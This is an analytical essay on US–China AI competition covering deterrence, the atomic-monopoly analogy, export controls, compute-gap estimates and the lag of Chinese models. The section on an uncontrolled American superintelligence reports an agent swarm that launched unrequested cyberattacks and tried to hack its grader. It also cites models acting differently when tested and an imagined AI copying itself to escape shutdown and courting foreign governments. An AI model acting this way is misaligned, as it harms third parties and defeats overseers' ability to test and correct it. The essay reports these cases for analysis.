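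Superintelligence would make the problem worse. Countries today have some reason to keep their treaties, because breaking them can mean losing trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, if it alone develops superintelligence, at over 50 percent. By definition, nobody could punish a country with that advantage. The speed of the shift also matters. Powell (2006) showed that the various commitment problems Fearon describes share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The two governments could keep adjusting their terms if America's advantage grew over twenty years, but if it grew in six months, Beijing would have to make a single decision quickly.

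Fearon does offer a solution, which is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. It may want to do so if that prevents an attack. European powers did this in earlier centuries, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The equivalent today might be for the United States to let China keep enough chips to run a comparable AI, or not to build the satellites and interceptors that would threaten China's missiles. China could check both for itself, but the United States would lose some of the advantage it had raced for.

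*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that better lie detection might show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that an AI could refuse to help its country disempower others. Lie detection does not help much with Fearon's problem, since honest leaders can change their minds or lose office. A refusal built into the AI is more promising, but China would need to know that the model it had inspected was the one the Americans were running, and that nobody could retrain it later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that AI systems able to bind themselves could keep agreements more easily, but could also make more credible threats.

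### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

During its atomic monopoly, the United States did not even use the bomb to force Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded with an airlift and sent bombers to Britain. They were the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but he did not use them. The Soviet Union kept its independence and its empire even though it was far behind in the most important military technology of the time.

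Washington was much less generous with the technology itself. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. That year the United States also proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy everywhere. The Americans would give up their bombs only after inspections and controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow, and the plan failed. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the same obstacles.

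The comparison should reassure China only up to a point. America had around fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response, so an American attack would have been bloody and might have failed. A superintelligence that could disarm China with little bloodshed or risk of failure would remove that reason for restraint. It would also weaken Winter-Levy's reasons, because voters who would reject a surprise attack that killed millions might accept one that killed nobody.

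The Americans also thought they had more time than they did. In early 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Leaders who expect a monopoly to last have little reason to hurry, but an American president who knew that Chinese models were only months behind might feel pressure to use the advantage at once. A superintelligence might also help its owner invent new weapons and extend its lead in every field, which the bomb did not do. The years after 1945 suggest that China would be fairly safe from attack as long as the United States expected an attack to have serious consequences for itself, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would behave once it no longer expected that.

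### Coercion

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei mainly argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

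His policy on China is partly at odds with this. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Communist Party could pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies" (quoted by Bauschard). In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

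None of this calls for overthrowing the Chinese government, but Amodei has at other times described a larger gain for the United States. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his prediction that if China cannot get millions of chips, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a while. AI Frontiers cites his phrase "eternal 1991", meaning that the United States and its allies would permanently keep the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who has read this will probably not see the September essay as a plan for safety alone.

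Washington has already adopted some of the same measures. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, reports that the Commerce Department issued a new rule days before Trump left for the Shenzhen summit. The rule stopped Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers and tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Rhodium Group also explains why people who worry about safety come to support such rules. They reason that if AI is dangerous enough to require slower development, the United States can accept limits only if China slows down too.

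#### What the critics answer

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state-run *Global Times* quoted three researchers who criticised it, as Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The *Global Times* was likely to find critics, but Xiang's objection is serious, because a government will not readily help a rival to slow down safely if the rival plans to stay ahead permanently.

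Two American scholars, Goldstein and Salib (2026), reach a similar conclusion in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it in second place for good. They still want Washington to threaten "throttling", but as a way to get a mutual agreement rather than as a permanent policy. That would also be coercion, but China could end it by signing the agreement.

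Western critics agree on little else. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks any slowdown helps Beijing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for customers and investors is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to go public. He doubts the industry should regulate itself. Bauschard complains that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination.

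#### Defense against China, or the defeat of its government?

People who say that America must win often have different aims. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three fears about China. It might conquer or control the United States, it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or it might use AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow. The third would be a loss only to someone who wants to overthrow that government. He thinks Amodei comes close to this third fear in warning about autocracies that AI would make "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". But Amodei's sentence could equally refer to revolts by an autocracy's own citizens, which is probably the fairer reading.

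Stopping a Chinese attack requires good defenses and forces that roughly match China's, which the Party can tolerate, as it does now. The United States would need to be able to disarm a nuclear power to overthrow the Party. But a large enough lead would allow either, and Beijing can't know which aim a future president will choose.

Panickssery considers the fear of Chinese conquest unfounded. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has over 700. China also spends about half as large a share of its national income on its armed forces as the United States does. His claim that China has never attacked a country it does not border is too strong, since a Chinese fleet fought a war in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century. He concedes that a European in 1895 could have said much the same about the United States, which then had a tiny army and soon became a world power.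 His essay does not discuss Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as its own territory, so it would not consider taking Taiwan a foreign conquest.

Taiwan is also where an American lead could most easily cause a war. With a secure advantage, Washington could station troops there or recognise the island as independent, and dare Beijing to respond. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they believed American companies were close to AGI. They might prefer to act before the advantage became permanent.

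The Party, the state and the people would not bear the cost of American demands equally:

| What Washington might demand or do | The Party | The state | The people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose safety rules and inspections | Keeps power, but has to let foreigners into companies it supervises | Loses control over one crucial technology | Safer from a careless Chinese project |
| Deny chips and other technology | Can blame foreigners for slow progress | Falls further behind | Wait longer for better AI and what it produces |
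| Make Taiwan's separation permanent | Loses a cause on which it has staked its reputation | Loses a claim, but no territory it now governs | Lose little unless it comes to war |
| Replace the government | Loses everything | Survives, if at all, under a constitution that foreigners influenced | Might gain political freedom, or might suffer civil war |

Safety rules are the only demand in the table that could leave most Chinese people better off. An agreement that also bound American companies to those rules would protect Chinese people more, because the leading systems are American.

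### An American superintelligence that nobody controls

All these outcomes depend on the AI doing what Washington wants. If it does not, China shares the consequences of decisions in which it had no say. China cannot inspect American laboratories or order them to stop.

The evidence on how reliably companies can control their systems is mixed at best. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that had nothing to do with their task. Outsiders call this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could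 be able to take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents.

Testing may not catch such behavior in advance. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently when they do. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a system will behave in use. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043.

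Amodei remains fairly optimistic. In the November sequel he argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The incident shows that a leading American company can run agents that attack strangers' computers against its wishes, so people in Beijing can't safely assume that American AI will at least obey Americans. It does not refute Amodei, because today's agents are far from superintelligent and OpenAI could investigate what had happened.

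An AI trying to avoid being switched off could copy itself to computers anywhere. Rendall and colleagues quote the writer Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its code and detailed engineering instructions to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. He expects it to choose governments with little to lose and a lot to gain. If China had fallen far behind, it would fit that description and might accept an offer that a more secure government would refuse.

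How much it matters who builds superintelligence first depends on how likely AI itself is to cause a disaster. A reader commenting on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* illustrates this with extreme numbers. If AI had a 95 percent chance of causing disaster whoever built it, who came first would matter only in the remaining 5 percent of cases. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent, who came first would be almost all that mattered. The more likely Beijing thinks disaster is, the more reason it has to seek to slow both countries down instead of just catching up.

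### Would a large American lead make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner argues for a long lead because the United States could use part of it to work on safety. Amodei similarly believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argues that slowing down earlier would have achieved little because the AI of 2023 was too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's systems are worth studying.

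Even a small lead may be enough for ordinary precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. But a delay of a year or two would more than use up the current lead, which is measured in months.

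Other writers think the prospect of a decisive lead makes everyone reckless. Rendall and colleagues observe that unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI. The more valuable first place looks, the harder it is to wait. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that officials who think along the lines of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind as worse. AI Frontiers adds that if AI improves as fast as a decisive lead requires, safety methods that worked on one model might fail on the next before anyone had time to replace them.

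One of the two claims is about a lead the United States already has, and the other is about the race to get or keep one. A comfortable lead could allow caution but does not guarantee it. No single American company holds the national lead. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, OpenAI nearly matched it within weeks, so a company that paused for six months would fall behind its American rivals long before it fell behind China. This is why the second step in Amodei's plan is coordination between companies. He says some of that coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support.

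A country that slows down to make its AI safer can lose some or all of its lead. If the United States is seven months ahead and takes six extra months to test a model, China will be only one month behind, unless China also slows down. For China, that would be the best way for an American lead to end, because AI would be safer and the gap smaller. But the shrinking lead is also why American safety advocates want tighter export controls, which would let the United States slow down and stay ahead. China would be worst off if Washington tightened the controls and then did not slow down, because China would fall further behind and still face the danger that the delay was supposed to reduce.

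### The dangers of leading

China would not be safe if it got there first, because it would face several of the problems that the United States faces in this scenario, beginning with the risk of attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues that great powers will use force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. They might start with cyberattacks on data centers and go on to bomb power supplies or computing facilities. Most American writers imagine China attacking the United States, but if China led, the United States would have the motive to attack. It also has a much larger nuclear arsenal than China, and bases in Japan and South Korea.

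Nobody would believe Beijing's promises, either. It could point to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first and to its few foreign bases, but Washington would answer that these date from a time when China was weaker. One reader of Panickssery's essay argues that if China alone had superintelligence, and could take over the world easily and with almost no losses, it obviously would. Fearon's argument requires only that the Americans expect a much stronger China to ask for more than it does now, which is hard to doubt in the case of Taiwan.

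The country in the lead also meets each new danger first, with less time to learn from failures elsewhere. China can now read the reports on the OpenAI incident and prepare for similar behavior in its own models. If China were ahead, the accidents would happen in its own laboratories. Amodei expects projects linked to the Party to run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", although his best example of a dangerous failure comes from an American company. The leader has this disadvantage whichever country is better at preventing such failures.

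Superintelligence would also create a problem for the Party at home. AI Frontiers argues that whoever controlled an American superintelligence would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the army, and that one corrupt official, a coup or a hack could end American democracy. China has fewer independent institutions to lose, but the Party's rule depends on its command of the army and the police. A superintelligence stronger than both would shift power to the few people who could give it orders, who might be the engineers who built it or a general secretary who no longer needed his colleagues' support.

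## How large the compute gap is

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China, and most predictions that it will stay ahead are based on this advantage. Companies rarely publish how many chips they use, so estimates of US computing power range from 5 times China's to more than 20 times.

In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. King (2026) projected in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China would own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States this year, a ratio above 20 to 1.

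### Why the counts differ

King counts only the chips that Chinese companies own, not the ones they rent abroad, which explains part of the difference. The estimates also depend heavily on which chips analysts include and how many smuggled chips they assume. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, estimates that China has 15 percent of all AI compute but only about 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years.

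The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures chips' calculation speed or their memory bandwidth, which is how fast they move data in and out of memory. American rules have mostly limited calculation speed, so Nvidia designed chips for China that calculated slowly but had fast memory. Its H20 has about half the bandwidth of the B300, one of its most powerful chips, but calculates only about a sixteenth as fast. Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip reads the model's parameters from memory again and again. Chips like the H20 are therefore more useful to China for running models than for training them.

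The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, gives a much higher estimate of 31 to 1, but it counts only the new computing power each country would obtain in 2026 if China got no American chips, legally or through smuggling. The ratio for new chips gradually changes the ratio for all chips. If the United States starts a year with 10 units of compute and China with 1, and the United States adds 10 more while China adds a third of a unit, the ratio at the end of the year is 15 to 1.

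### Why China makes so few AI chips

The shortage begins with the machines that make chips. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it may not sell to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times to draw lines that an EUV machine could draw in one pass. As a result, SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometer generation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, already used a 4-nanometer process for the H200. Loosely speaking, a smaller number means more transistors fit on a chip and each uses less power.

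China can still buy many other chipmaking tools. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that China keeps getting equipment even though American companies face limits on selling and servicing it. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allied countries to adopt the same limits.

The next problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Without it, an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted HBM sales to China and tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

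Memory may now limit China's production of AI chips more than processors do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all this capacity for Huawei's Ascend, the main Chinese AI chip, it could make tens of millions of processors a year, but Huawei could not sell most of them as AI chips without enough memory to go with them.

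Low yields make both shortages worse. The yield is the share of chips that work. If a wafer has room for 80 large processors, an 80 percent yield gives 64 good ones and a 40 percent yield gives 32, for about the same cost. SMIC's repeated exposures give it more chances to misalign a layer. Stacking memory also lowers yields. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of being good (an illustrative figure), only 66 percent of finished stacks will work.

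Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of about $160 billion for each of the four American companies, or about nine times as much. This gap does not prove that money is the main constraint, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise money for them.

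#### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's AI chip output with Nvidia's, using assumptions that were deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Those chips would have about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

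These projections date from 2025. If Huawei's chips stayed as good as they were, Nvidia's total output would have to rise more than twelvefold in two years for Huawei's share to fall as far as the last one projects. But even if Nvidia's output rose only fivefold, Huawei's share would be just 5 percent. If Huawei made 20 million chips in 2027, which would take roughly the output SemiAnalysis considers possible for processors, its share would still be only about 10 percent on the Council's figures.

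China has been making better chips, and more of them. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap in computing power and data transfer, but expected production bottlenecks to keep China behind. They were replying to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had said that China was "right behind us". Huang's claim is easier to defend for the quality of individual chips than for the number China can make.

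### Ways around the controls

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports estimates that over 1 million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. All were versions that Nvidia had deliberately made less powerful. How much compute China gained depends heavily on which models they were. A million H20s would have the same throughput as about 60,000 Nvidia B300s, but a million H800s, an earlier and much faster model, would match about 400,000.

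Huawei has also allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, as many as the Council assumed Huawei would produce in 2026. Some of the apparent growth in Chinese chipmaking may therefore have come from Taiwan, and SMIC would have to replace that supply now that TSMC checks its customers more carefully.

Renting was easier than smuggling because until November 2026 it was mostly legal. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence to buy advanced American chips since 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. But they could rent chips owned by someone else and use them over the internet. Nobody knows how much they rented. King calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be increasing China's compute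 by over 60 percent. On her figures, China owns so little compute that renting about 3 percent of the US total would be enough.

The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that American officials investigated whether Megaspeed's chips had also ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. If so, enforcement was weaker than the rules required.

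The third way to get American chips is to buy them with the US government's permission. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some sales to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The main chip was the H200. It was no longer Nvidia's best, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the same generation, according to the Institute for Progress's analysis of the decision. Companies have tended to keep using older chips to train frontier models for about four years.

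Few H200s went to China at first, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that shipments had stopped, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). If these chips were all H200s at about $30,000 each, China got about 80,000 of them. An H200 does roughly 40 percent as many calculations per second as a B300, so they would equal about 32,000 B300s.

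The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that with chips in short supply, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. This is true, but the effect on the American side is small. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10. Moving one unit to China would cut the ratio from 7:1 to about 6.3:1, almost entirely because China would have more compute.

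### The rules of November 2026

The Commerce Department released its rule on overseas rentals on November 15. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A footnote in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), explains that an executive order requires the name change, so the rule's "advanced SI models" are today's frontier models.

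The rule took effect on November 19. Anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data center will supply a significant amount of compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. A data center that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them, far too few to train a frontier model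 in a reasonable time.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. American companies building there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Chip factories outside China now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip ordered by a Chinese designer is not a restricted AI chip, which should make it harder to repeat what Huawei allegedly did with TSMC. On November 23 the department separately put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology.

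| How a Chinese company might get compute | What is in force in early December 2026 | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Buy American chips for use in China | Sellers need a licence, and Washington considers some chips case by case | More approvals, although Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy them through a foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary's suppliers need a licence | Front companies that hide who owns them |
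| Rent them abroad | Suppliers need a licence above the limit, and existing data centers have until February 17, 2027 to get one | Smaller rentals, and systems that recommend products or videos |
| Have a foreign factory make its own designs | Factories must presume that advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise | Front companies again |
| Make chips in China | Sellers need licences for much American chipmaking equipment and for HBM | Older tools, and some equipment from allied countries |

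The exemption for recommender systems could be important because companies such as ByteDance use large numbers of chips to choose what people see, and an inspector may find it difficult to tell whether a chip is ranking videos or training a chatbot. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's statements about past rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them. The department is taking public comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the rule.

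Chinese models can also reach customers without Chinese companies renting chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so American data centers can run it. This gives Chinese companies users and some revenue, but not chips for training the next model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* predicts serious trouble for Chinese developers, who are losing access to rented chips while American companies try to stop them from learning from American models' answers.

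### Will the gap close?

The best argument that the gap will close is that export controls push Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. When these companies could buy from Nvidia, they had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker hardware and unfamiliar software. ITIF's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) argues that restrictions have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened rival AI suppliers. Huang made much the same case while he ran Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China.

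China also has plenty of power and state money. City Journal reports that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in one year, and that the state-owned Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to finance AI computing centers. Cheap electricity lets China run more of its less efficient chips to do the same work, but neither power stations nor loans can replace missing chips. City Journal argues that China would be poised to overtake the United States without the export controls, so its case depends on whether China can get around them.

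American policy could narrow the gap faster than Chinese factories can. The Institute for Progress estimated that if Washington allowed sales to China of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's B300, the American advantage in new compute for 2026 would shrink from 31:1 to less than 4:1. Two B30As provide about as much computing power as one B300, and a training cluster built from them would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster.

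Without such sales, the gap could easily widen. Huawei has to increase its output as fast as Nvidia does just to keep its small share, and Nvidia can use better factories and memory. American companies are also spending far more. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the gap to grow as the next generation of chips arrives, but it worries about the longer term because China keeps buying the tools to make its own chips.

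#### How long new factories take

Even with the right tools, building and equipping a new chip factory usually takes about two years in East Asia and often longer elsewhere. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Engineers may need another year or more to get good yields from a new process.

Memory factories can be somewhat quicker to set up for a company that already makes memory. In April 2024 SK Hynix announced that it would build M15X, a South Korean plant for HBM and other memory, and planned to complete it by November 2025, with large-scale production to follow. Converting a line in an existing factory saves construction time. A Chinese company would probably still need longer than SK Hynix, because it has less experience with stacking chips and would have to find substitutes for tools it can't import. Chinese factories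 that break ground now are unlikely to make much difference before 2029.

#### Forecasts to 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two American policies and compared all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers under supervision. The ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 by 2030, or to 3 to 1 if China also expands its own chip production. In the second scenario, Washington cracks down on smuggling and rentals and stops licensing H200s. The ratio in 2027 is 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, which suggests that these routes would otherwise provide about half of China's compute. By 2030 it reaches 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly.

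Enforcement therefore matters most in the next few years, and China's own factories matter more by 2030. Strict controls combined with a successful Chinese chip industry lead to the same 5 to 1 gap as looser controls combined with an unsuccessful one. Rhodium Group guesses that Washington will follow neither policy consistently, because it fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree with each other.

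AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which argues that the United States will stay ahead, accepts that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favor China more than an earlier one would. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, China will have to rely on the chip factories it already has or is building, plus any chips it can buy, rent or smuggle. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had time to build several more generations of factories, and perhaps to make its own EUV machines.

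## How many months behind the gap puts China

A 7 to 1 advantage in compute is hard to interpret until we convert it into months. If China trailed by two months, it could respond to most American breakthroughs before they changed much, but a two-year lead is the kind Aschenbrenner thinks could decide a war.

### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of g every year in both countries, and that the leader has R times as much as the follower. After t years the follower has gᵗ times what it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = R. That gives

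lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g).

Effective compute grows because companies install more chips and find better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, but a common guess is 3 times a year, roughly what Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024. Multiplying the two gives g = 9.9. If R is 10, the lag is 2.30 / 2.29 years, or about 12 months.

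The table applies the formula to some compute ratios that analysts have published or forecast, with chip growth fixed at 3.3x a year.

| US compute relative to China's | Lag if algorithms improve 2x a year | 3x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 7 to 1 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 12 to 1 | 16 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 20 to 1 | 19 months | 16 months | 13 months |

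The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so doubling the ratio adds only about three and a half months in the middle column. Analysts who disagree about whether the United States has 5 or 20 times China's compute therefore differ by only about seven months in their estimates of the lag.

The formula's most important assumption is that both countries use a similar share of their compute for training and research. American companies have more customers to serve, so their share may be smaller. If, for illustration, they use 30 percent for training and research while Chinese companies use 60 percent, a 7 to 1 American advantage in total compute shrinks to 3.5 to 1 in training and research, and China's lag falls from ten months to under seven.

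The formula also treats each country as one developer, although companies train the models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The formula further assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and grow at the same rate. If China's supply of chips only doubled each year, China would need 13 months instead of ten to make up a 7 to 1 gap.

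### What the models show

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open-weight models and closed American ones shows roughly how far behind China is. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. An earlier estimate using the index put the lag at three months and 7 points.

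Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release, Kimi K3 by 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind than any of these Chinese models, at 175 days.

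By December 3, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way rises daily and drops when such a model comes out. Moonshot had also been selling access to Kimi since October 23, which would make the lag at launch about 52 days. All these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as today's best open-weight one, which doesn't directly tell us how long China will need to match today's best American model.

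Others think China is further behind. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency in November 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine with public questions, but by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on public questions, or on very similar ones, without making it much better at anything else.

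#### Why some benchmarks show near parity

In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). That same month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low performance gap of about 3 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

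These percentages are a poor guide to how many months China is behind. On the Progress Index, Kimi's score of 337 is only 8 percent below the 368 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, yet an American model had reached Kimi's level three months earlier. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Six weeks after Kimi's launch, and after American companies had released new models, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. Some of the drop may also come from changes to the index, since Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis uses different tests in different versions of it.

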